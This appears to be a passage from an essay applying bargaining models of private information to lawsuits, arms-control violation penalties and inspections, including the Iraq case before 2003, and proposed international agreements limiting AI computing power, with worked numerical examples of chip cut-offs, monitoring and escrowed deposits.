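Lawsuits allow a closer comparison between different kinds of cost. The two sides can settle or go to trial, a trial costs both of them money, and one side often knows more about the case. The legal scholar Lucian Bebchuk modelled this in *Litigation and Settlement under Imperfect Information* (1984), about a decade before Fearon's article. In the model, the uninformed side makes a single offer, and the case goes to trial if the other side refuses it.

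Suppose a plaintiff sues for $100 and makes the offer, as A does in the examples about war. The defendant knows how careful it was and therefore how likely the plaintiff is to win. The plaintiff knows only that this chance is equally likely to be anything from 30 to 90 percent. A trial costs each side $15. (These figures are an illustration, not Bebchuk's own.)

If each side pays its own costs, a defendant with the strongest case expects to lose $45 at trial: $30 in damages and $15 in costs. A defendant with the weakest case expects to lose $105. The plaintiff's best demand, found by the same method as A's best offer, is $75, which half of the possible defendants refuse.

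The table compares this with higher trial costs and with a loser-pays rule, under which the losing side pays the costs of both.

| Who pays | Trial cost for each side | Expected loss, strongest defendant | Expected loss, weakest defendant | Plaintiff's best demand | Chance of trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each pays its own | $15 | $45 | $105 | $75 | 50% |
| Each pays its own | $25 | $55 | $115 | $65 | 17% |
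| Loser pays both | $15 | $39 | $117 | $87 | 62% |
| Loser pays both | $25 | $45 | $135 | $85 | 44% |

Raising each side's own costs by $10 works like a flat cost of war. The gap between the strongest and weakest defendants stays at $60, and the plaintiff asks for less.

Under the loser-pays rule, the total cost of a trial is still $30 in the third row, but a defendant with a weak case will probably pay all of it, while one with a strong case probably won't. The gap between the two defendants grows to $78, so the plaintiff demands more and the chance of a trial rises. Bebchuk also found that higher trial costs make trials less likely and that a loser-pays rule makes them more likely.

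Higher costs reduce the chance of a trial even under the loser-pays rule, although by much less. In the examples of war, by contrast, doubling or tripling B's costs made war more likely. Higher trial costs increase both the total waste and the gap between defendants, but the added waste discourages trials more than the wider gap encourages them. The comparison therefore supports the view that unequal costs make settlement harder, but it doesn't show that every increase in unequal costs makes conflict more likely.

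The defendant's private information is also different, because it concerns who would win a trial, not how much the defendant would mind one. Real changes to the rules also affect more than settlement talks. A loser-pays rule might discourage weak claims or encourage both sides to spend more on lawyers. Comparing the number of trials before and after the change would mix these effects together.

### Average costs and unequal costs

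The death tolls of wars vary widely. According to *Price of War*, deaths average 3.5 percent of the prewar population in countries where wars between states take place, compared with 0.74 percent for other wars. Death rates also vary more among wars between states, a few of which are far deadlier than the rest.

Differences in death tolls between wars don't directly measure the spread of types, because everyone might have been able to predict them from the size of the armies. The figures also leave out the wars that states avoided, which in the bargaining model would have cost B more on average. Thoenig estimates that diplomacy lowers the cost of the average war between nearby countries by about 1.1 percent of consumption, because the disputes that would have caused the most destructive wars are more likely to be settled.

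Thoenig's model includes private information, but he has no data on what leaders know, so he sets η, the measure of private information, at 16.3 percent of consumption for every pair of countries. He chose this value to roughly match how much the estimated cost of war varies between pairs. But that variation doesn't measure uncertainty within a pair, and η might be much lower for leaders who know each other well than for leaders who rarely speak.

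The choice of η can make a large difference. With η at 16.3 percent, the model gives Russia and Ukraine a 94 percent chance of settling a dispute peacefully in 2018. If η were 20 percent, with trade and the cost of war unchanged, that chance would fall to 62 percent.

A laboratory experiment could vary the spread of possible war costs while keeping the average the same. In the $100 example, A's war cost would always be $20. B's cost would be equally likely to be anything from $10 to $30 in one group, and anything from $0 to $40 in the other. If players behaved as the model assumes, the first group would never fight and the second would fight 25 percent of the time. Real players often refuse low offers because they seem unfair, so the experimenter would need to separate those refusals from the ones caused by a low cost of war. B's average cost is $20 in both groups, so a study that measured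 only the average could not explain why one group fought more.

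## Penalties for breaking arms control agreements

An arms control agreement limits the weapons that a state may build or deploy. A state that breaks one may face a *violation penalty*, such as sanctions, a cut-off of supplies or a military strike. The bargaining model applies because the penalty raises that state's cost of conflict, but the penalty's effect depends on when the bargaining happens. A state can make new demands while an agreement is in force and the other side already faces a penalty for leaving it. Or the two sides may still be negotiating the agreement, so neither can break it yet.

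### A new demand under an existing agreement

Suppose an agreement limits B's weapons, and A demands tighter limits or wider inspections. B can comply or attempt a *breakout*, exceeding the limits openly or secretly. If B breaks out, A imposes the penalty and the two sides end up in an arms race or a war. B therefore faces the same choice as a state deciding between a settlement and war, with the penalty added to its cost of war.

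Coe and Vaynman (2019) make a similar simplification in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. Their model treats all of A's possible responses to B's arming as the same kind of costly action, whether A invades, launches limited strikes, imposes sanctions or builds more weapons of its own.

In the $100 example, suppose the prize is the military advantage that the limits will decide, and the present terms are worth $40 to B. As before, a confrontation costs A $20 and costs B anything from $0 to $40, so without a penalty, the chance of a breakout is 25 percent.

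Two penalties would each cost B $20 on average. One freezes $20 that B holds abroad, whatever B's type. The other is an embargo that would cost the most resolved type nothing and the least resolved type $40, so B's total cost would range from $0 to $80.

| Penalty for a breakout | What imposing it costs A | Chance of a breakout if the terms stay at $40 | Terms that A would choose | Chance of a breakout at those terms |
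|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 25% | $40 | 25% |
| Frozen money | $0 | 0% | $30 | 0% |
| Embargo | $0 | 12.5% | $20 | 37.5% |
| Embargo | $20 | 12.5% | $30 | 25% |
| Embargo | $40 | 12.5% | $40 | 12.5% |

The frozen money is a flat cost, and it removes the risk of war even though A demands more. The embargo is a proportional cost. If it costs A nothing, A demands so much that the risk is higher than with no penalty.

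An embargo usually hurts the state that imposes it, for example through lost exports, and the last two rows include this cost. If the embargo would cost A $40, A does best to leave the terms unchanged, and the threat of an embargo halves the risk. A penalty therefore backfires when B's exposure is private and uneven, A would bear little of the cost, and A is free to use the penalty to demand more.

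An agreement could deal with the last of these conditions by ruling out new demands until it expires. If A kept to that rule, the terms would stay at $40 and both penalties would work as their supporters expect. But A gains from breaking the rule, so the rule would need its own penalty.

Making the penalty expensive for A keeps it from making harsh demands, but may also keep it from enforcing the agreement. In the appendix to their article, Coe and Vaynman assume that A can threaten only what it would be willing to carry out once B had cheated. If A would rather tolerate B's new weapons than pay for an embargo, B has no reason to fear one.

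### What heavy penalties make possible

While the terms stay the same, a heavier penalty makes every type of B that it would hurt less willing to break out.

Without penalties, states may also never reach an agreement. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, points out that states have no reason to negotiate seriously over a deal they expect nobody to keep. An agreement with some risk of breakout may be better than the arms race that would occur without one.

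A heavy penalty can also reduce how much inspection an agreement needs. In Coe and Vaynman's model, B can secretly try to build a banned weapon, and A may or may not catch B in time. Suppose, with invented figures, that an attempt costs B $2 and has a 10 percent chance of success. If B would be $80 better off armed than punished, the attempt is worth 10 percent of $80, less the $2 cost, or $6.

B also has something to lose, because A rewards it for complying. Suppose the agreement saves the two sides $20 between them compared with its collapse. A can offer B a reward of up to $20, since with any larger reward A would do better to let the agreement collapse. B loses the reward if its attempt succeeds, because A then sees the weapon, or if the attempt fails and A detects it. If A detects a share τ of the failed attempts, B's expected loss is

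(0.1 + 0.9τ) × $20.

To deter B, this must be at least $6, so A has to detect at least 22 percent of failed attempts.

Now suppose A makes the punishment $20 worse for B at no cost to itself. B would be $100 better off armed than punished, which makes an attempt to arm worth $8, but B now has $40 to lose. A needs to detect only 11 percent of failed attempts, half as many as before.

However, the heavier punishment works here only because A sometimes catches B before the weapon is ready. If A could never detect a failed attempt, increasing the penalty would make no difference, because B would also escape punishment if it succeeded.

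### Holding out for better terms

States have to settle the terms of an agreement before they can carry it out, and Fearon models these steps as two connected stages. In the first, two states choose between two possible deals, and each prefers a different one. Each holds out in the hope that the other will concede, and the lack of an agreement harms both while they wait. In the second stage, they carry out the chosen deal, and either can cheat for a while before the other notices. If either cheats, cooperation ends for good.

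Political scientists had mostly argued that states cooperate more easily when they care about the future, because the threat of losing future cooperation deters cheating. Fearon agrees that caring about the future makes a deal easier to enforce, but he finds that it can also make the deal harder to reach. A state that expects to live with the terms for a long time has more to gain from holding out for better ones.

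Let *D* be the yearly difference between a state's better and worse deal, *r* the rate at which states discount the future, and *c*₁ and *c*₂ the yearly costs to each state of having no agreement. If neither state concedes at the start, the average delay is

*D* / [*r*(1 + *c*₁ + *c*₂ − *D*)].

In Fearon's example, *D* is 1, each state's cost is 5 and the discount rate is 10 percent. The average delay is one year, and the states have a 63 percent chance of reaching agreement within that time. With a discount rate of 5 percent, the average delay would be two years, and the chance of agreement within one year would be 39 percent. These figures describe the slowest outcome the model allows. In other outcomes, one state may concede immediately.

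Raising the costs of having no agreement has the opposite effect. If these costs doubled to 10 for each state, the average delay before an agreement would fall to six months. An expensive arms race therefore gives both sides a reason to settle quickly and makes them less willing to cheat later and return to the race.

A violation penalty is different because it hurts nobody until the agreement exists. Fearon's model has no separate penalty of this kind, but his argument suggests its effect. If a penalty makes an agreement likely to last 20 years instead of five, a concession worth $10 a year is worth about $200 in total instead of $50. The harm from waiting another year for that concession stays the same, so both sides have more reason to hold out, which may delay the signing.

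Fearon also considers the case where each state knows only its own cost of having no agreement, which can be anything from 1 to 2. With a discount rate of 10 percent, a state with a cost of 2 concedes immediately, one with a cost of 1.5 is prepared to hold out for about four years, and one with a cost of 1.1 for about 17 years. The average delay is almost 11 years. Waiting is therefore a costly signal of resolve. Fearon warns that the long delays may depend on there being only two possible deals. When states can propose any compromise, delays are still long in some models, but there are none in others.

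Fearon's main example is the arms race of the 1950s. In a memo of June 1955, the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, argued that the Soviet economy could not keep up with American military output forever, and that this gave the United States its "maximum bargaining power", which he did not want to give up for little in return. Fearon takes the memo as evidence that Dulles was holding out for better terms. Matthew Evangelista, who studied the same negotiations, concluded that most American officials preferred an unlimited arms race to any agreement they could realistically get. If he is right, there was no deal for the two sides to hold out for. The memo fits Fearon's reading better, since Dulles expected American strength to help in a later bargain.

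States may also hide their interest in an agreement. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* says that if supporters of arms control in Washington, Beijing and Moscow seem too eager, the other side may demand concessions in unrelated political disputes. In the bargaining model, a state that shows how badly it needs an agreement reveals that it is unresolved.

### Inspection and military secrets

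A penalty is useful only if A can find out that B has broken the agreement. Alex Debs and Nuno Monteiro argue in *Known Unknowns* (2014) that hidden arming can lead to preventive war, in which A attacks to stop B from becoming stronger. A new weapons programme takes time to change the balance of power, and A can attack before it does. If A could see the programme, it could threaten certain punishment, and B would not start one. If A can't see it, A may attack on a suspicion that turns out to be wrong.

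In a reply on the blog Duck of Minerva, the political scientist David Lake writes that such a war is more likely in their model when the attacker is very uncertain about the programme, expects to lose little by fighting, and expects an attack to remove the threat. As in the bargaining model, a state is more dangerous when it has little to lose from conflict.

Coe and Vaynman think this explanation is incomplete, because B could end A's uncertainty by letting inspectors in, and inspections cost very little compared with an arms race or a war. They argue that B refuses because inspectors learn other things too. A visit to check that a base holds no banned missiles may also show A how to attack the base. Inspections therefore have to reveal enough for A to trust the agreement, but not so much that A would do better to attack. When no level of inspection meets both conditions, there is no agreement.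 In their model, an agreement would always be possible if inspections revealed only whether B was complying, however tempting it was to cheat.

The naval treaties between the world wars needed no inspections, because a battleship took years to build and spies could see it in the dockyard. Armies and air forces were harder to limit. A factory could switch from civilian to military aircraft, so France wanted inspections, but Britain refused. The British Admiralty feared that inspectors would discover how low its stocks of war material had fallen. France might then have stopped believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

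The United States and the Soviet Union faced the same difficulty over intermediate-range missiles, which moved on launchers and could escape detection by satellite. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections anywhere and at any time, but then realised that it couldn't accept them itself. The 1987 treaty allowed more limited inspections. At one Soviet factory, for example, the Americans planned to use a sensor that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Political change may have helped too. According to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, Vaynman argues in a 2026 book that uncertainty caused by new leaders or social unrest can make arms control possible.

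Some technologies make the problem worse than others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) compares 24 weapons technologies by how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, and by how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use them. A needs more inspection when the uses are hard to tell apart, and each inspection exposes more secrets when the technology is widely used. States failed to reach agreements on almost every technology with both features, such as drones and cyber weapons. They had more success with nuclear technology. Its military and civilian uses are also hard to tell apart, but it has a narrow range of uses, so inspectors see less that is unrelated to the agreement.

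Inspection can also affect A's demands, because it may show A where to strike and so lower A's cost of a confrontation. In the $100 example with no penalty, cutting that cost from $20 to $10 would raise the chance of a breakout from 25 to 37.5 percent. A heavier penalty reduces the amount of inspection needed, so it can help to avoid this danger, even if the penalty itself might tempt A to demand more.

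### What B is doing and what B would endure

In Coe and Vaynman's model, A knows how much a conflict would hurt B but not whether B is secretly arming. In the bargaining examples, A does not know how much the conflict would hurt B. Inspection is meant to show what B is doing and may reveal very little about what B would endure.

With the embargo that would cost A nothing, even if inspectors proved that B had kept to every limit, A would still know only that a breakout would cost B between $0 and $80. A would therefore make the same demand, and the chance of a breakout would still be 37.5 percent. Good inspection can thus confirm that B is complying just before A demands more than B will accept.

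Some inspections would also reveal B's endurance. Inspectors might see how much fuel B has stored or notice that its officers are unhappy with the government. If A learned B's exact cost, the risk would disappear, as before, but B's average payoff would fall from about $26 to about $16, and no type of B would gain. Even a B with no banned weapons or military secrets may therefore resist inspection to stop A from learning how much it can demand.

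### Iraq before 2003

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States wanted Iraq to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and to prove that it had done so. The United States used sanctions and limited strikes, encouraged rebellion, and finally invaded in 2003. Iraq turned out to have no such weapons. According to Coe and Vaynman, it had suspended its programmes by 1996, though it planned to restart them once the sanctions ended.

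They argue that Iraq obstructed inspectors mainly because Saddam Hussein feared for his survival. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had placed agents in inspection teams. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but inspecting them would also have revealed how his guards protected him. The Special Security Office was responsible for both concealing the weapons programmes and keeping him safe. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed involved sites tied to his security, and captured recordings show Saddam and his officials discussing the danger inspections posed to the regime.

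American officials mostly took the obstruction as proof that Iraq was hiding weapons. They were wrong, and they also seem to have misjudged how much Saddam would endure. A threat to overthrow a leader is much less effective if he thinks complying could also get him overthrown. Saddam may therefore have been far more resolved on this issue than his country's weakness suggested, and a heavier penalty would have done little to change that.

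The case fits part of the argument about penalties, because the United States kept asking for more access without understanding why Iraq refused. But Coe and Vaynman explain its demands by its need for proof that Iraq had disarmed. They offer no evidence that the United States demanded more because it saw that Iraq had more to lose, so their account doesn't show that a heavier penalty led to a harder demand.

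Debs and Monteiro attribute the Iraq war to American uncertainty about Iraq's weapons programmes, and say that Iraq could not prove it had none. Coe and Vaynman reply that enough inspectors could have proved this. After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group searched the country thoroughly at a modest cost. But it could do this only because Saddam had already fallen, so its success doesn't show that he could have safely allowed the same search.

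Lake doubts that uncertainty was the problem, because nearly everyone in the Bush administration was already convinced that Iraq was developing the weapons. He also thinks Saddam kept up the ambiguity to deter Iran and a possible revolt by Iraq's Shia majority. Coe and Vaynman reject this account of his motives, although he could have feared both foreign enemies and American spies. Neither motive fully explains why he didn't give way when an invasion was almost certain, a question Lake thinks bargaining theory has not answered.

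Another possibility is that the United States had grown tired of paying to contain Iraq. Coe argues in *Economic Origins of War and Peace* that states sometimes fight because keeping the peace would leave both sides worse off than a war. Years of sanctions, inspections and limited strikes could have made peace with Iraq look worse than war.

Whether it did depends on what American leaders thought a war would cost, and Lake argues that they badly underestimated this. They judged success by whether they removed Saddam and ignored the cost of governing Iraq afterwards. Lake treats this mistake as something the bargaining model leaves out, but the model does predict that a state that underestimates its own cost of war will make harder demands and be more willing to risk a refusal.

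## Penalties in agreements to limit AI computing power

Training one of the most capable AI systems takes thousands of specialised chips. These chips are expensive, only a few companies make them, and a large data centre is hard to hide. Proposals for international limits on AI therefore focus on *compute*, the chips and data centres that developers use to train and run AI. An obvious way to punish a violator is to cut off its supply of chips. But a country's rivals may not know how much that would hurt it, so the result about resolve may apply here too.

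### What a violator would face

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) draft a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop anyone from building AI smarter than humans at every cognitive task. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and believe such AI could cause human extinction.

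The draft measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single arithmetic steps. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly less than developers used for models near the state of the art in August 2025. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, and smaller runs would have no oversight. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility open to inspection.

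If the treaty's governing council found a violation, it could order more monitoring, make the violator give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions". Scher and colleagues say it might become necessary to destroy the chips of a country that kept violating the agreement. Countries outside the agreement would get no AI chips.

At first the council's only members would be the United States and China, and it could act only by consensus, so each could veto an inspection of its own sites or a penalty against itself. Each would therefore probably fear only the penalties that the other was willing to impose alone.

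A second proposal, Plan A, comes from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. According to *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), the two countries would agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause in 2035 when AI had reached the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. During the pause, each country would declare its compute, inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and developers could train models only in audited facilities.

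The US and China are discussing much less than this. In September 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to a dialogue on "super intelligence", their new name for AI. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The agreement also includes a channel for reporting AI incidents (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). In November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two sides also expected to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Bessent expected the two sides to advance the dialogue when their leaders met in Shenzhen (Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*).

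After that meeting, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement included this. Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. The reported topics did not include a limit on compute.

There is no agreement to limit AI computing power yet, but the United States already restricts sales of advanced chips to China. It still licenses some, such as Nvidia's H200. The existing restrictions make cutting off chip sales a weaker penalty for violating a future agreement, because the United States can only threaten to stop sales it still allows.

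### Why a pause might last 18.9 months

Gan models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind it. Both stop making their AI more capable, but either could secretly start again. If the follower restarts, the leader has to find out and restart its own programme before the follower catches up. Gan calls the time available for this the response window.

If the follower starts a secret programme when the pause begins, it could catch up with the leader in 12 months, twice its lag. Most of its early progress comes from copying the leader, and it has less left to copy as it gets closer. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, and in the model their compute doubles every six months, so a secret programme that starts later runs faster. After a year of pause the follower could catch up in 8.6 months, and after two years in 5.7, although the visible gap between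 the countries has not changed.

The leader proposes an agreement with a given level of monitoring, which the follower can accept or refuse. If the follower refuses, both countries race and each gets a payoff of 1.0. If both pause, each gets 2.5 before paying for monitoring. A country that advances secretly and succeeds gets 3.2, while one that keeps waiting as its rival advances gets 0.6. If the rival's advance is detected in time, the waiting country would rather restart and get 1.0 than keep waiting and get 0.6, so its threat to restart is credible.

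Let *q* be the chance that monitoring exposes a secret advance within the window. Advancing is then worth 1.0 with probability *q* and 3.2 otherwise, so a country prefers to comply if

2.5 ≥ 3.2 − 2.2*q*.

This requires *q* to be at least 32 percent. Detection doesn't have to be nearly certain, because a country that cheats risks a lot for a small additional gain.

A pause is worth 1.5 more to each country than a race, so neither will pay more than 1.5 for monitoring. In Gan's example, that buys enough inspection to expose a secret programme after 18 months on average. At that rate, inspectors need 6.89 months to have a 32 percent chance of finding it in time. The follower's catch-up time falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9 of the pause. After that, monitoring strong enough to deter cheating would cost more than 1.5, so both countries would rather race.

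How long cooperation could last depends heavily on the assumptions. If monitoring cost half as much, cooperation could last until month 31.8, but if it cost twice as much, the pause could not begin. Cooperation could last only until month 10.9 if there were a two-month delay in restarting the leader's programme, or if compute doubled every three months. If the follower had as much compute as the leader but was still six months behind, it could catch up in 4.4 months, and the pause could not begin at the original monitoring cost. If both countries did the same safety research and could verify it, the pause could last until month 25.5, because it would be safer and so worth more.

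Gan describes the national payoffs and monitoring costs as illustrative. The model assumes that inspectors' findings are always true and public, and it leaves out renegotiation and any effect of the pause on investment in chips. Each country may hide what it is doing, but both know what a race, a pause or a successful breakout would be worth to the other. The 18.9-month figure therefore does not account for uncertainty about resolve.

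A small extension, which is not Gan's, shows how that uncertainty could matter. Suppose the follower also loses 0.5 if monitoring exposes it in time. Cheating becomes less attractive, the window it requires shrinks to 5.4 months, and the pause can last until between months 25 and 26. Now suppose the loss could be anything from 0 to 1, and only the follower knows its size. The average is still 0.5, but a follower that would lose nothing is as tempted to cheat as it was without the penalty. If the leader insists on monitoring that deters the follower whatever its loss, the pause again ends at month 18.9. To prolong it, the leader would have to accept weaker monitoring and some risk of a breakout.

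### When the secret is what a state would do

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, study a different kind of private information. They consider a future in which the United States gains such a large lead in AI that it could dominate its rivals indefinitely. A rival that expects this may attack first. The rival does not know whether the United States is restrained and would leave it alone, or is aggressive and would use its lead against the rival.

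In their games, the United States first sends a signal, and the rival then decides whether to start a preventive war. As an invented example, suppose this war would cost each side $20, dominating the rival would be worth $50 to an aggressive United States, and being dominated would cost the rival $100.

The United States could try to show that it is restrained by paying an amount now that doesn't depend on what it does later. But a restrained United States would pay at most $20, since that is all it would lose in the war. An aggressive one would pay up to $70, because avoiding the war would also give it the chance to dominate. So any price high enough to put off the aggressive type would also put off the restrained one.

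A cost that the United States would bear only if it used its lead can work. If that cost is at least $50, even an aggressive United States has nothing to gain from domination, so the rival no longer needs to know which type it faces.

Patell and Guest suggest creating such a cost with an escrow, in which a third party holds something valuable that the United States would lose if it broke its promise. For example, the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country over which it has little control and use them remotely. If it broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy them. Patell and Guest call the idea speculative. Advanced AI could make a country so rich that the deposit no longer mattered to it, or so strong that it could take the chips back.

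They also consider the possibility that a restrained government later becomes aggressive. With the figures above, the rival attacks if it thinks the chance of this is more than 20 percent. If war cost the rival $40 instead of $20, the threshold would be 40 percent. Higher costs make war less likely in this game because the rival can only attack or wait, and can't use those costs to demand more.

### What a rival cannot see about compute

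Scher and colleagues do not model bargaining, and Gan leaves out private payoffs, so applying the resolve result to compute is an inference from the bargaining model. Suppose an agreement already limits compute, and A demands tighter limits. If B refuses and breaks out, A cuts off B's chip supply. B's loss depends on several things that A may not know.

B may have hidden chips. Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China each to assume that the other is hiding some. They think intelligence services can probably find data centres with as few as about 10,000 H100s, but smaller ones would be harder. B may also be able to make more chips at home than A thinks. A could count B's existing factories and still misjudge how quickly their output could replace imports.

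Even if A knew how many chips B would lose, it might not know how long B's leaders would put up with the loss or how much they valued advanced AI. A government that sees AI as essential to its survival would suffer more from a cut-off than one that sees it as just another industry, but it would also endure more to avoid tighter limits.

A complete count of B's chips would also show inspectors roughly how long B could manage without new ones. B may therefore conceal its chips to keep A from demanding more, even if it never plans to break out of the agreement, and A could easily mistake the concealment for cheating.

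### Short and long cut-offs

Suppose the extra compute B would keep under looser limits is worth $100, each side has an even chance of getting its way in a confrontation, and the confrontation costs A $20. B's only loss is the cut-off. As in the earlier examples, A then chooses terms that risk a refusal if the spread of B's possible losses is larger than the smallest joint loss.

The effect of a longer cut-off depends on what B is hiding. If B is hiding its ability to make chips, it loses between $0 and $5 a month for as long as the cut-off lasts. If B is hiding a stock of chips, it loses nothing until the stock runs out, after zero to eight months, and then loses $5 a month.

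| Length of cut-off | B's loss if it hides production | Chance of a breakout | B's loss if it hides a stock | Chance of a breakout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | $0–$20 | 0% | $0–$20 | 0% |
| 8 months | $0–$40 | 25% | $0–$40 | 25% |
| 12 months | $0–$60 | 33% | $20–$60 | 0% |
| 16 months | $0–$80 | 37.5% | $40–$80 | 0% |

With a four-month cut-off, the types differ so little that A has no reason to gamble. An eight-month cut-off gives A a reason to gamble, and the chance of a breakout is 25 percent in both cases.

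If A then doubles the cut-off to 16 months, B could lose as much as $80 in either case. If B relies on its own factories, a B with good ones still loses nothing, so the spread of possible losses doubles and the risk rises to 37.5 percent. But if B relies on a stock, even the largest stock runs out before the cut-off ends. Every type of B then loses an extra $40, and A makes an offer that all of them accept.

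A severe cut-off is therefore safer against hidden stocks than against hidden production. A will often be unsure about both, and over several years production probably matters more, because a stock runs out while new factories keep producing. The threat of a cut-off also gives B a reason to build those factories, so a penalty that hurts every type of B at first could later barely hurt a well-prepared one.

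Scher and colleagues describe enforcement that begins with diplomacy, sanctions and visa bans and could then escalate. Escalating gradually gives A time to learn from B's reaction, although even an unresolved B may hold out for better terms. It also gives B time to finish its training run, which matters much more for AI than for most weapons if a breakout could succeed within months.

### A deposit that B would lose

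A could instead ask B to leave a deposit of known value with a third party when the agreement begins, which B would lose if it broke out of the agreement. The draft treaty already allows the council to require a violator to hand over hardware, but the violator can refuse. Holding B's chips in another country from the start would prevent B from refusing.

The next table starts with the eight-month cut-off and a B that is hiding its production. Each added penalty would cost B $20 on average.

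| Added penalty for a breakout | Terms that A offers B | Chance of a breakout |
|---|---|---|
| None | $40 | 25% |
| Eight more months of cut-off | $20 | 37.5% |
| Eight more months, which also cost A $20 in lost sales | $30 | 25% |
| $20 deposit that the third party destroys | $30 | 0% |
| $20 deposit that the third party gives to A | $20 | 25% |

If nobody receives the deposit after a breakout, it works like the frozen money in the arms control example and removes the risk. If A receives it, the risk stays at 25 percent. B still loses $20, but A gains $20, so a confrontation destroys no more than before, and A demands another $20. Paying the forfeited money to the injured side as compensation would therefore remove A's reason to be careful, even though it would look fair. The third party should destroy the deposit or use it for something that does not benefit A.

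Losing a deposit of money, like having a bank account frozen, is a smaller loss relative to the prize for a B that values the prize more. A deposit of chips would avoid much of this problem, because a B that values compute twice as much would also value the chips twice as much.

Chips also become obsolete. If B deposited a fifth of its compute and its total then doubled every six months, as in Gan's model, the deposit would be 2.5 percent of the total after 18 months, so B would have to keep adding to it. Patell and Guest suggest increasing an escrow over time for a similar reason.

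A deposit could also restrain A. Suppose the present terms are worth $40 to B, and A can threaten the 16-month cut-off at no cost to itself. A can expect $56.25 if it keeps these terms and $61.25 if it demands terms worth $20 to B. The demand gains A only $5, so losing a deposit of slightly more than $5 for reopening the terms early would deter it. B would be about $15 better off on average and could give A something in return for agreeing to the deposit.

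Small deposits can work here because both sides expect to remain subject to the agreement. If a new demand or a successful breakout would give one side lasting control of the other, the deposit would have to be worth as much as that control. Neither government seems likely to hand over so much.

### Shifts in power

An agreement to limit compute could change who would win a later confrontation. Powell's commitment problem would then arise even if both sides knew each other's costs, so uncertainty about resolve may not be the main danger.

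Suppose the prize is worth $100 in each of the next four years, and a confrontation now would settle who gets it for all four. B has an even chance of winning, and the confrontation would cost it $20 whether it wins or loses, so it expects $180. If B instead accepts tight limits on its compute, it can keep the whole $100 this year, but its chance of winning falls to 10 percent from next year. B would then expect only $10 from a confrontation over the remaining three years, and A would have no reason to offer it more. B can therefore count on only $110 from accepting, compared with the $180 it expects from a confrontation now, so it refuses.

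A higher cost helps in this case, because B would accept the limits if the confrontation would cost it $100. A penalty can therefore reduce the danger from a shift in power while increasing the danger from uncertainty about resolve. Which effect is larger depends on how much military power comes from compute, and nobody knows that yet.

A shift in power can also make the penalty ineffective. As Patell and Guest point out, a state with a decisive lead may no longer care how other countries treat it. Cutting off B's chip supply therefore has to hurt B before its breakout succeeds, but if B already has enough chips to finish the breakout, it doesn't need new ones in the meantime.

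The threat may not be credible either. Gan's main example assumes that the leader will restart its programme if the follower cheats. When Gan uses the much higher risks in the AI Futures Project's scenario, the leader would at first rather wait than join a race that would probably end in catastrophe. Its threat becomes credible only after 6.1 months of safety research, and cooperation is then possible only until month 10.4. Stopping chip sales is less dangerous than restarting a race, so A might be more willing to do it.

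### The danger of having no agreement

A penalty that makes a breakout more likely may still be worth having if countries would not sign an agreement without a penalty. Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which Patell and Guest cite, argues that a race to superintelligence is self-defeating. In Gan's scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 80 percent in a full-speed race and 27 percent if both countries pause for a year.

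Suppose every breakout returned both countries to the 80 percent risk of catastrophe. With a 37.5 percent chance of a breakout, the overall risk would be about 47 percent. A better-designed penalty that kept the chance of a breakout at 25 percent would reduce the overall risk to about 40 percent. The agreement would therefore lower the risk by more than 30 percentage points even with the worse penalty, and the better penalty would lower it by about seven more.

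This calculation leaves out the harm from the confrontation, which could be a war between nuclear powers. It also relies on Gan's assumption that the danger ends once the first country completes its development. If the other country's programme stays dangerous, even a two-year pause leaves a 79 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 99 percent for a race. That weakens the case for accepting a riskier penalty, though the calculation still favours an agreement.

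### Whether anyone could enforce the limits

All of this assumes that A would notice a breakout. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that detection could become much harder. If past trends continue, the number of operations needed to train a model of a given ability will fall to a third each year. After three years, a model that once took 10²⁴ FLOP to train would take about 4 × 10²². Sixteen H100s, the largest group of chips that the draft would leave unmonitored, could train it in about a month.

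For this reason the draft would also ban research that makes training more efficient. Such research would be harder to police than a large data centre, because a few researchers with ordinary hardware might make an important discovery. Scher and colleagues would rely partly on interviews and protected whistleblowers. They think their agreement could work if countries adopted it soon, but they accept that the political will does not exist.

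Enforcement is more likely to be partial than to fail completely, at least while the most capable systems need large data centres. If it did fail completely, the size and form of the penalty would hardly matter. Under partial enforcement, inspectors would catch some violations and miss others, and each government would have to guess whether its rival was cheating and how much punishment that rival could stand.
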